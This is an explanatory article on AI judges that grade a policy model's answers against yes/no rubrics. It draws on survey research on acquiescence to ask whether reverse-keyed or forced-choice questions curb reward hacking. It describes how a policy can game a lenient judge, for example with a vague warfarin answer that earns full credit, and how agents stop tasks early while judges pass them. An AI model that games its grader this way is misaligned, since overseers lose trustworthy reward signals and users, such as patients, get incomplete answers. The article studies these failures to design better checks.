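# Can balanced question design stop a policy from exploiting an AI judge's tendency to say yes?

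## What is yes-saying, and how could a policy profit from it?

Yes-saying, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is the tendency to answer yes or agree regardless of what a question asserts. It has long been a problem in opinion polls and personality tests. It now also matters in training language models, because developers use one model, the judge, to mark the work of another, the policy, often by asking the judge a list of yes/no questions about that work. These marks shape what the policy learns to write. If the judge says yes too easily, the policy can get high marks for poor work.

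Researchers call the model that marks answers the judge (some papers write "verifier" or "grader") and the model being trained the policy. The reward is the score calculated from the judge's verdicts, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers can often do without a judge in mathematics or programming, because a simple program can compare the final number with an answer key or run the code against tests. A reply to a patient's question about medicines can't be checked so easily.

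For such tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each make one checkable statement about the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, and weighted each criterion 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. The judge then checks the criteria one at a time. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), it reads the prompt and the answer and returns a yes-or-no verdict on a single criterion with a short justification.

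To turn the verdicts into a reward, developers commonly add up the points of the satisfied criteria, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the total weight, so that long and short rubrics give comparable rewards:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which gave somewhat better results overall. The sum of yes/no verdicts is the form in which yes-saying is easiest to follow.)

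In each training step of their experiments, the policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to the same prompt. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored all 16. The training algorithm then compared the scores within the group and adjusted the policy's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. The judge's scores were the policy's only feedback on the quality of its answers.

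### An answer that half meets its rubric

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has four criteria of equal weight:

1. The answer states that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.
2. The answer tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first.
3. The answer suggests paracetamol instead and gives its maximum daily dose.
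4. The answer lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

The policy writes an answer that warns of bleeding, sends the patient to a pharmacist, suggests paracetamol without giving a dose, and tells the patient to look out for anything unusual. The answer meets criteria 1 and 2. It meets only half of criterion 3 and only hints at criterion 4, so neither counts as met. It deserves a reward of 2/4, or 0.5. A judge that passes every doubtful criterion marks all four as met, so the policy receives 1.0.

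Real judges do pass such cases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 verdicts in which the judge used for training credited a criterion that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as when it names paracetamol but not the dose. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated. In the rest, it matched the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the precise claim.

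Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The false-accept rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of met criteria that it fails. In the warfarin example, the judge passed both unmet criteria and both met ones, so its false-accept rate is 100% and its false-reject rate is 0%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, defines the same rates for verdicts on whole answers and calls them false positive and false negative.

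Published figures need care because papers use different denominators. For GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with the panel. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The false-accept rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts, so it must be higher than 10.3%. In the warfarin example, false accepts make up half of all verdicts, but the false-accept rate is 100%.

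*Checking the Checkers* also gives a compact formula for what the errors cost. If a judge's mistakes depend only on whether the work is truly good or bad, bad work earns on average the false-accept rate, and good work earns 1 minus the false-reject rate. The advantage of good work over bad is therefore

$$1 - \text{false-accept rate} - \text{false-reject rate}.$$

Good work keeps an advantage of 0.85 when the rates are 10% and 5%, and no advantage with the warfarin judge's 100% and 0%. But the condition at the start of that formula matters a lot, because a judge's mistakes usually depend on *how* an answer falls short, and the policy can profit from that.

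### Where the profit comes from

Even a generous judge will fail a criterion that the answer does not touch at all. So put the answer above, which is vague on criteria 3 and 4, next to one that is silent on them and one that meets them in full:

| Answer | Criteria truly met | Deserved reward | Reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on 3 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vague on 3 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
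| Full | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training on the judge's scores pushes the policy to answer vaguely rather than say nothing, although the vague answer is no better under the rubric. It gives the policy no reason to replace the vague answer with the full one, so a policy can get top scores without ever learning the maximum dose of paracetamol.

The judge's measured error rate also changes. The three answers in the table have four unmet criteria in total, and the judge passes two of them, a false-accept rate of 50%. Once the policy writes only vague answers, the rate is 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training is therefore a weak guide to what will happen during training. A loophole is a kind of bad answer that a particular judge tends to accept. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses training runs to show that which loophole a policy exploits first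 depends on both how often the policy already writes that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. The product of these two frequencies is the loophole's exposure.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against GPT-4o-mini, the reward from that judge rose sharply, while the reward the stronger panel would have given the same answers rose much less and then levelled off.

False rejects also do harm, because withholding reward from good work can slow or misdirect learning, but false accepts reward bad work directly. A lean towards acceptance is therefore worrying, and *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found three wrongly accepted runs for every one wrongly rejected.

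### Agreeing with the question or approving of the answer

A judge that passes too much may have either of two faults, and a rubric score alone cannot tell them apart.

Survey researchers call yes-saying acquiescence. The standard way to detect it is to ask people whether they agree with a statement and with its reversal, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing." Anyone who agrees with the first should disagree with the second. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, reports that across seven studies an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. Across ten studies, 52% agreed with an assertion but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, though the two figures should match. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10% and finds it comparable in yes/no questions, the format most rubrics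 use.

The reasons people do this are less settled. Psychologists tend to point to agreeable personalities, and sociologists to deference towards an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick adds that people look for reasons to agree first, and some tire before they get to the reasons to disagree. We would need evidence to apply any of these explanations to a language model. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts in several wordings, such as whether a clause was valid or void, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. In English the models mostly leaned towards the word "no", even where "no" amounted to agreement. The models were not marking another model's answers, but the result is reason enough not to assume that a judge that accepts too much is a yes-sayer.

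The other fault is leniency, a term from research on workplace appraisals. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* (Cheng, Hui and Cascio, 2017) describes lenient supervisors as giving more generous ratings than the work might justify. Reversing a question reverses the error of an acquiescent respondent, who leans towards the word yes, but rewording it does not change the error of a lenient rater, who thinks too well of the work.

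The warfarin answer, for example, leaves out the maximum daily dose. A positively keyed item, on which yes counts in the answer's favour, would be "Does the answer give the maximum daily dose?" A reverse-keyed item would be "Does the answer leave out the maximum daily dose?" The correct replies are no and yes. An acquiescent judge says yes to both, while a lenient judge says yes to the first and no to the second. Only the reverse-keyed item distinguishes the two faulty judges, because they give the same reply to the other.

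Much of the literature on AI judges has this ambiguity. *Judging the Judges* (2024), for example, models a lenient judge as one that decides properly with probability $P_c$ and marks the remaining answers "correct" with probability $P_+$. Its false-accept rate is then $(1-P_c)P_+$ and its false-reject rate is $(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$. A judge that decides properly in 80% of cases and marks 90% of the rest "correct" has a false-accept rate of 18% and a false-reject rate of 2%. The judge in the warfarin example is the extreme case, with $P_+ = 1$. The model describes the pattern well, but as long as yes always counts in the answer's favour, a yes-saying judge would produce the same error rates as a lenient one.

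In rubrics, a yes usually counts in the answer's favour. Gunjal and colleagues include "pitfall" criteria for common errors, but word even these positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a yes earns points. The reward formula of Mahmoud and colleagues allows negative weights, with which a no helps the answer, but every weight in their data was positive. Survey researchers would recognise this as a questionnaire on which agreement always raises the score.

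### Balanced questions and balanced answer options

Survey researchers have three main remedies for such a questionnaire. They can add reverse-keyed items, on which a yes counts the other way. They can build balanced scales, with equal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that habitual yeses should cancel out. Or they can use forced choice, in which the respondent picks between alternatives instead of agreeing with a single assertion. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends forced choice over asking people to agree or disagree.

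The warfarin rubric can be balanced by rewording criteria 3 and 4 as "The answer leaves out the maximum daily dose of paracetamol" and "The answer lists no signs of bleeding", and giving credit for each only when the judge says no. A judge that says yes when unsure then gives the vague answer 0.5, the reward it deserves. But a lenient judge says no to both reworded criteria and still gives the answer 1.0.

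The result also depends on which criteria are reversed. If the developer had reversed criteria 1 and 2 instead, the rubric would be just as balanced, but the two doubtful criteria would remain positively keyed and the yes-saying judge would still give 1.0. This matters less in a personality test, where many items measure the same trait and the errors average out, than in a rubric, where the criteria mostly concern different things.

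"Balanced scale" also has a second meaning. Pollsters call a single question balanced when its wording or answer options present both sides equally, such as a scale that runs from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate" with the same number of steps on each side. Every question in a questionnaire can be balanced in this sense even if none of them is reverse-keyed.

An experiment by the polling firm YouGov shows that balancing a question in this second sense may achieve little. YouGov asked one random group of Britons whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine, and 22% agreed. A second group saw the same question with "or disagree" added, and 24% agreed, a difference within the margin of error. YouGov asked a third group whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, and only 17% chose "too little". This third version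 is an item-specific question, which means that its options name the quantity at issue, so there is no assertion to agree with. No group saw a reverse-keyed version, so the experiment does not test a balanced set of questions.

Whether balanced questions can stop a policy from exploiting a judge therefore depends on which fault the judge has. They can offset a tendency to say yes, but not a tendency to overrate the answer. It also depends on whether any protection lasts through training, which reinforces the answers that still get undeserved approval under the reworded questions.

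## How do survey researchers counter yes-saying, and does it work on people?

More than a hundred studies have found that some people will agree with almost any assertion, as Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) note in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Krosnick's estimate of about 10% is lower than the share of people who agreed with both a statement and its reversal. Some of the people who agreed with both probably misread a question or held a view that fitted neither version. The same is presumably true of the people who disagreed with both.

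Saris and colleagues report some evidence for each of the three usual explanations for yes-saying: politeness, deference, and a half-hearted search of memory that stops at the first reasons to agree. In the last case, someone who hears "I rarely feel sad" thinks of a few good weeks and agrees. On another day the same person hears "I often feel sad", thinks of a few bad evenings, and agrees again.

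The choice of remedy depends on why people say yes. A better question might bring out an opinion that someone is hiding to be polite, but a person who is barely trying may have no opinion to bring out.

### The argument that response styles are a myth

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer argued that response styles, or habits of answering a certain way whatever the question, were largely a myth. If yes-saying were a stable habit, people who do it on one questionnaire should also do it on the next, but different measures of yes-saying often correlate only weakly. *Acquiescent Response Tendency*, a defence of balanced scales republished online in 2005, identifies these weak correlations as the main argument of critics such as Rorer.

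Researchers balance scales as a precaution against yes-saying. Suppose agreeing with any item on a scale of authoritarian attitudes raises the score. If less educated people then score higher, they may be more authoritarian or they may simply agree more, and a researcher can't tell which from the scores. In *The American Voter* (1960), Campbell and colleagues attributed the link between low education and authoritarianism to yes-saying. To justify balancing the scale, a researcher doesn't need to prove that yes-saying is a stable trait, only that it might otherwise explain the result.

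Another reply accepts part of Rorer's case. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recalls that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items that people don't know how to answer. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, concludes that agreement bias is a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Authoritarianism scales have ambiguous items, all scored in one direction, and the article interprets the bias as a fallback for people who are uncertain.

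This view would explain the weak correlations, because someone who is unsure how to answer one questionnaire may know exactly how to answer another. It also implies that researchers can't measure a person's yes-saying once and subtract it from every later answer, so they have to deal with it in each questionnaire.

### Reverse-keyed items and how they cancel the bias

A cheerfulness scale might have two items, "I rarely feel sad" and "I often feel sad", each answered from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreement with the second item means less cheerfulness, so the researcher reverses its score by subtracting the answer from 6, then averages the two scores.

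Suppose a rather gloomy person belongs at 2 on this scale but shifts every answer one step towards agreement. They answer the first item with 3 instead of 2. They answer the second with 5 instead of 4, and reversing the 5 gives 1. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, the correct score. If both items had been positively keyed, the score would have been 3.

The cancelling works less well at the ends of the scale. A very cheerful person who belongs at 5 can't agree any more strongly with the first item, but the same one-step shift moves their answer to the second from 1 to 2, which is reverse-scored as 4. Their average is 4.5 instead of 5, an error that two positively keyed items would have avoided. Someone who agrees strongly with everything scores 5 and 1, an average of 3, however cheerful or gloomy they are. Saris and colleagues object to balanced scales partly because balancing puts yes-sayers near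 the middle, and there is no reason to think they belong there.

Many surveys have only one question on a topic, so there is nothing to average within a person. Researchers can instead give the question to one random group and its reversal to another. Let $Y^*$ be the share of people who really hold the belief, and $\delta$ the amount by which yes-saying moves the result. The two groups then give

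$$Y_{\text{positive}} = Y^* + \delta, \qquad Y_{\text{reversed}} = Y^* - \delta.$$

The average of the two results is $Y^*$, and half the difference is $\delta$.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025) used this method in six surveys in the United States and China. The surveys included 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, many of them from earlier studies. One group might see "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and another "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". On all but one question, measured belief was higher with the original wording than with the reversed wording.

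Some of the gaps were large. For example, 64% of people endorsed the statement that the director of the FBI had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. The formula puts real belief at 43% and the effect of yes-saying at 21 points in each direction. Only one question, about whether the government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a gap in the other direction, of 12.5 points. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias.

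Hill and Roberts also found more yes-saying on claims that suited people's own politics. This fits the memory-search explanation, since reasons to agree with such claims come to mind more easily. Education at first seemed to reduce yes-saying, as older research had found. But the survey company had coded the education level of 14 people with missing information as −3105, and once Hill and Roberts corrected this, more educated respondents showed more yes-saying.

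*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a 2025 replication, found an explanation for this odd result by repeating the experiment on the original online platform and on a panel with better-quality respondents. The gap between the two wordings averaged about 15 points in the original data and 12 in the repeat on the same platform, but only 5 on the better panel, where education made no difference. The likely cause was people who rushed through the survey or lied about their degrees. On the original platform, the link with education persisted even among people who had passed the attention checks. Low effort explains the difference between panels much better than politeness does, which suggests that choosing respondents well can reduce yes-saying as much as rewording the questions can.

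### The cost of turning questions round

Reversed questions are harder to answer, particularly when they contain a "not". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) reviews the psychological evidence. In one experiment, people judged whether statements such as "6 is not an even number" were true, and made errors on 35% of those with a "not" and 2% of the affirmative ones. In another, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 for a question with one negative and 7.6 for a question with two.

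A question can be reversed without a "not". In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish errors on items that run against the rest of the scale, items that contain a negation, and items built around the opposite concept. "I am not generally happy" contains a negation, while "I am generally sad" uses the opposite concept. Reversing a question can still lower data quality even without a "not". In one of the experiments by Saris and colleagues, statements that doctors "rarely" do something produced much poorer data than statements that they "usually" do it.

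Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) found in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* that people made more errors on reversed items, and took longer to answer, when they needed more mental steps to compare the item with what they believed. Neither inattention nor acquiescence could explain this pattern.

A person who agrees with both versions of a statement may have misread one of them rather than be a yes-sayer. A cheerful person who overlooks the "not" in "I am not generally happy" agrees with both that statement and "I am generally happy", while a gloomy person who makes the same mistake disagrees with both. In a mostly cheerful group, misreading looks like yes-saying. Balancing doesn't correct this error, because both people end up in the middle of the scale.

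Misreading can't explain the main result of Hill and Roberts, though. In their surveys, 24% agreed that people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the reversed statement. If the 24% was correct and one person in ten overlooked the "not", the reversed question would have put support for violence at 29%, not 12%, because the misreaders would have come mostly from the large majority who oppose it. When only a minority holds a belief, misreading raises the support measured by the reversed question and yes-saying lowers it, so yes-saying was clearly the stronger effect here.

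Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) recommend that researchers keep using reversed items in their review, *Misresponse to Reversed and Negated Items in Surveys*. These items can make a scale less reliable and can make one trait look like two in a statistical analysis, but they also control yes-saying, interrupt mechanical answering and cover more of what a concept means.

### Item-specific questions

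Saris and colleagues would rather drop the agree/disagree format. To say whether you agree that "I am generally a happy person", you have to recognize that the question is about how often you are happy, decide how often that is, and translate your answer into a degree of agreement. The last step can make the response ambiguous, since a person may disagree because they are unhappy, because they are neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are *always* happy and find "generally" too weak. An item-specific question, such as "How often are you happy?" with answers from "never" to "always", removes that step.

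Four experiments compared the formats within the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. Everyone answered three questions on a topic in the main interview. About an hour later, randomly assigned groups answered questions about the same three matters, usually in another format. In the experiment on doctors, everyone first said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Later, one group said whether they agreed that doctors "usually" do this, and another group said whether they agreed that doctors "rarely" do.

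From the correlations among the answers, the researchers estimated what share of the variation in each question's answers came from people's real opinions. They call this share the question's quality:

$$\text{quality} = \text{reliability} \times \text{validity}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that reflects people's opinions rather than their personal habits in using that format. Such a habit shows up when a person's answers on three different topics resemble each other more in one format than in another. The table gives the range of average quality across questions and versions of each format.

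| Topic | Countries | Quality, agree/disagree or true/untrue | Quality, item-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors do (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.18–0.40 | 0.74–0.76 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.44–0.51 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.21–0.47 | 0.76–0.81 |

Part of the difference comes from when the questions were asked. The item-specific questions on admitting immigrants had a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 in the main interview, but 0.76 to 0.77 when a group answered them again an hour later. The agree/disagree versions also came at that later stage, so the fair comparison is about 0.76 against 0.44 to 0.51, still a large advantage for the item-specific questions.

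Item-specific questions are better for more than one reason, and it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from removing yes-saying. In both immigration experiments, the agree/disagree questions did worse mainly on validity, as one would expect if some people agree with everything. But the same pattern would appear if people differed in what they take "strongly" to mean. In the job experiment, validity was close to 1 in both formats, and the item-specific questions were better only on reliability.

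The table leaves out one question from the doctors experiment because the item-specific format failed on it. When people were asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, quality was only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the better of the two agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know the answer, in which case changing the answer options wouldn't help.

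Item-specific questions take more work because the researcher has to write new answer options for each one. Adding more steps to an agree/disagree scale is no substitute. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009) found in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* that scales with 7 or 11 steps gave worse data than scales with 5.

These experiments also could not detect errors that are the same in every question format. If a person exaggerates how secure their job is in every format, the statistical model counts the exaggeration as part of their opinion. High quality here means that people answer consistently, not necessarily truthfully.

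### Choosing between opposed statements

The term "forced choice" covers two different techniques. In opinion polls, it usually means choosing between two opposed views. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on question wording, used a pair of statements about crime. One was that individuals are more responsible for crime than social conditions are, and the other was the reverse. In the agree/disagree format, each randomly assigned group saw only one statement, while in the forced-choice format everyone saw both and picked one.

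A small calculation shows what goes wrong in the agree/disagree version. Suppose that a share $a$ of the public agrees with whatever it hears, and that a share $p$ of the others blames individuals. The two groups then agree with their statements at the rates

$$a + (1-a)p \quad\text{and}\quad a + (1-a)(1-p),$$

which add up to $1 + a$. If $a$ is 20% and the rest of the public is evenly split, 60% agree that individuals are more responsible and 60% agree that social conditions are. A newspaper could report either figure as a clear majority. With forced choice, agreeing with everything is no longer possible.

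Yes-sayers still have to pick an answer when given a forced choice. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer consider the possibility that people agree mostly when they have no real opinion. Such people might answer a forced choice at random, which would make them much harder to spot. The agree/disagree format would then have an advantage, because it pushes them all in one direction, and a researcher with a balanced set of questions could identify them and correct for them.

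There is little evidence on whether this happens. Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice version of their questions and found no sign that it was better, though they had no independent measure of what people believed. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* still favors, in most cases, a method from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The method shows people a claim and its reversal side by side and asks them to pick the one more likely to be true.

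### Respondents with a motive to fake

The people discussed so far have little to gain from how they answer. Job applicants filling in a personality questionnaire have a reason to pick whichever answer makes a good impression, whether that is yes or no. They agree with "I finish my work on time" and disagree with "I often miss deadlines".

A balanced scale does not prevent this. On a five-point scale, the applicant answers 5 to the first item and 1 to the second, which becomes 5 after reversal, so the average is a perfect score. The applicant answers "never" to an item-specific question about how often they miss deadlines. Opposed statements do not help either, because the applicant can easily tell which one an employer wants to hear.

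The other technique, forced choice, addresses this problem by pairing statements about different traits, such as "I finish my work on time" and "I make new colleagues feel welcome". The applicant has to choose the one that describes them more accurately. The statements are equally flattering, so the wish to impress gives the applicant no reason to prefer either.

To see why the matching matters, suppose that the appeal of a statement to the applicant is the sum of how well it fits, $t$, and how flattering it is, $s$, multiplied by the strength of the wish to impress, $m$. The choice between statements A and B then depends on

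$$(t_A - t_B) + m(s_A - s_B).$$

The second term is zero when the statements are equally flattering, however badly the applicant wants the job. Otherwise, a strong enough wish to impress outweighs the truth, so forced choice without careful matching can leave plenty of room for faking.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) describe how to do the matching in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, which adapts the technique to language models that answer personality questionnaires. They started with 98 statements, each rated from 1 to 9 for how desirable the characteristic is in an adult. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements on different traits. Paired statements differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

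Scoring is more complicated than for ordinary questionnaires. If each choice gives one point to the trait of the chosen statement, every applicant gets 30 points in total from 30 pairs. An applicant who is strong on all five traits and one who is weak on all five can both get six points on each. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They compare a person's traits with one another but don't allow the fair comparisons between people that an employer needs.

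Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares developed a way round this. Their statistical model treats each choice as the result of a comparison between two hidden quantities, one per statement. Each quantity depends on the person's level of the relevant trait, $\theta$, and on how closely the statement reflects that trait, $a$. The model then works backwards from all the choices to the trait levels that best explain them. In the version that Okada and colleagues use, people can also say how much better one statement fits, and the answer depends on

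$$\frac{a_B\theta_B - a_A\theta_A}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The resulting estimates place different people on a common scale.

Okada and colleagues cite a substantial body of research, including a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow (2019), which found that people fake less on forced-choice questionnaires than on ordinary rating scales. The advantage is clearest when the stakes are high. Forced choice is the only remedy here with evidence from people who were trying to get a good score.

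### What each remedy assumes about the respondent

Reverse-keyed items cancel out yes-saying only if it is equally strong for both wordings. Hill and Roberts call this assumption untested and advise researchers to publish the results for each wording as well as the average. Respondents must also understand the reversed question as well as they understand the original, which the experiments on negation make doubtful. Even when yes-saying cancels out, the answers still reflect the person's own view, including any wish to flatter.

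With item-specific questions, the researcher assumes that people have an answer and will give it if asked directly. That is reasonable when the topic is their own job, but much less so when it is what doctors keep from their patients. With opposed statements, the researcher assumes a little less, since people only need to know which side they lean towards. But if they lean neither way, the researcher has to hope that their guesses don't favour one side, such as the option that comes first.

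Matched pairs can work without honest answers, but only if the respondent finds the two statements equally flattering. The raters judged how flattering the statements were with adults in general in mind. Someone applying for an accounting job can guess that "I finish my work on time" will count for more than "I make new colleagues feel welcome", so the pair no longer matches. The technique also needs two different traits to compare. It can help an employer find out whether an applicant is more punctual than welcoming, but an employer who wants to know only whether the applicant's work is good has no equally flattering alternative to offer.

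## Do AI judges accept too much?

Many AI judges accept too much, especially when they have to find the fault in plausible work without a correct answer to compare it with. Others fail good work more often than they pass bad work, and most of those tested on school essays mark more harshly than people do. A developer needs to know which kind of judge they have before applying a remedy for yes-saying, because making an overly strict judge stricter would add to its errors.

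### Feedback on students' programs

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had each of 14 language models write feedback on the same 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all the feedback, labeling each comment as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, the feedback, and a corrected program from the model that wrote the feedback.

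Human experts labelled the comments from six of the 14 models, about 6,000 in all. About 7.5% were invalid because they suggested something incorrect or described code that wasn't in the student's program.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a false-accept rate above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

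The judges often accepted the same invalid comments. Only 2% of the invalid comments were rejected by all 14 judges, while 26% were accepted by all 14. Switching to another judge in the group would not have caught any of that 26%.

These figures cover a single task and models from 2024 and 2025. Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", but leniency would explain the two error rates just as well.

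### Agents that stop too early

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found a similar tendency to say yes in judges of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by clicking and typing. They collected about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, and OSWorld has tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The judge saw the screenshots and actions from a run and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures.

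The correct labels came from the benchmarks' own checking scripts. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the faulty scripts in VisualWebArena, after which the scripts matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent never compared prices, and it stopped after adding an item to the cart, without paying. The judge passed the run and gave reasons why it was correct.

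The table shows results for five of the 14 judges, over both benchmarks.

| Judge | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 96% |

All 14 judges were better at accepting successful runs than at rejecting failed ones, but the gap was much smaller for the stronger judges. GPT-5 caught more than twice as many failures as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though its accuracy on successful runs was 10 points lower. It still accepted 22% of failed runs, while rejecting only 14% of successful ones.

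The judge's errors were at least partly systematic. When Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts on each web run, it was right 91% of the time on successful runs but only 48% of the time on failed ones.

The judges also missed a larger share of failures when the agent was stronger. On the same web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which completed 33% of its tasks. It caught 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 47% of its tasks. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, caught 42% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o and 28% of those of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent.

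Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of failures whether the weaker agent was built on Gemini 2.0 or on GPT-4o, so a bias toward Gemini agents can't explain the drop.

Some failures are easier to see than others. In OSWorld, three judges caught on average 41% of the failures in runs of up to 10 steps, but 89% in runs of more than 30 steps. Agents almost never succeeded in such long runs, and many failed in obvious ways, such as repeatedly opening irrelevant programs. A test built from the runs of weak agents will therefore make a judge look better than it is. This also matters for training, because an improving policy will probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges catch.

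False accepts also made the judge a poor supervisor, because an agent whose failed run is accepted isn't told to try again. When Andrade and colleagues let a judge send the web agent back to work, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%.

*OSReward* found that the most common mistake of every judge of computer-using agents was passing an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all errors. False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

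### Checklists

The test closest to rubric scoring is in Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026). Zhu wrote a checklist of ten claims for each of 15 science questions, then assembled 210 short answers, each containing a random selection of those claims. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the missing claims with decoys, which were sentences on the same subject that stated something else. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes or no to each checklist item.

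Zhu built the answers and so knew which claims they contained. This removes a common objection to studies of leniency, that the human markers may have been too strict.

On the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. It made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, and the two rates imply that about 84 of them were false accepts. The false-accept rate is uncertain because only 13 questions were left in the sample (95% interval: 5.5% to 15.5%), but the judge clearly errs toward accepting.

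The judge was right on 95% of individual claims, but small errors in one direction can add up when verdicts are combined. When an answer needed six of the ten claims to pass, the judge was right about whether it passed only 90% of the time.

Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the 10.4% average makes the judge look stricter than it is on those few items and more lenient than it is on most of the others. The difficulty of the material also mattered. On an earlier, easier version of the test, scores from judges in the same model family matched the true scores almost perfectly.

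### Judges with the same accuracy and opposite errors

More recent models differ in whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 answers to very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge saw the question, the official answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had to say whether Gemini's answer was correct. The researchers tested each model with three versions of the instructions and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 judge set-ups.

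The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and 68% of their errors were false accepts. That share varied greatly between models of similar accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of errors that were false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 44% |
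| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41% |

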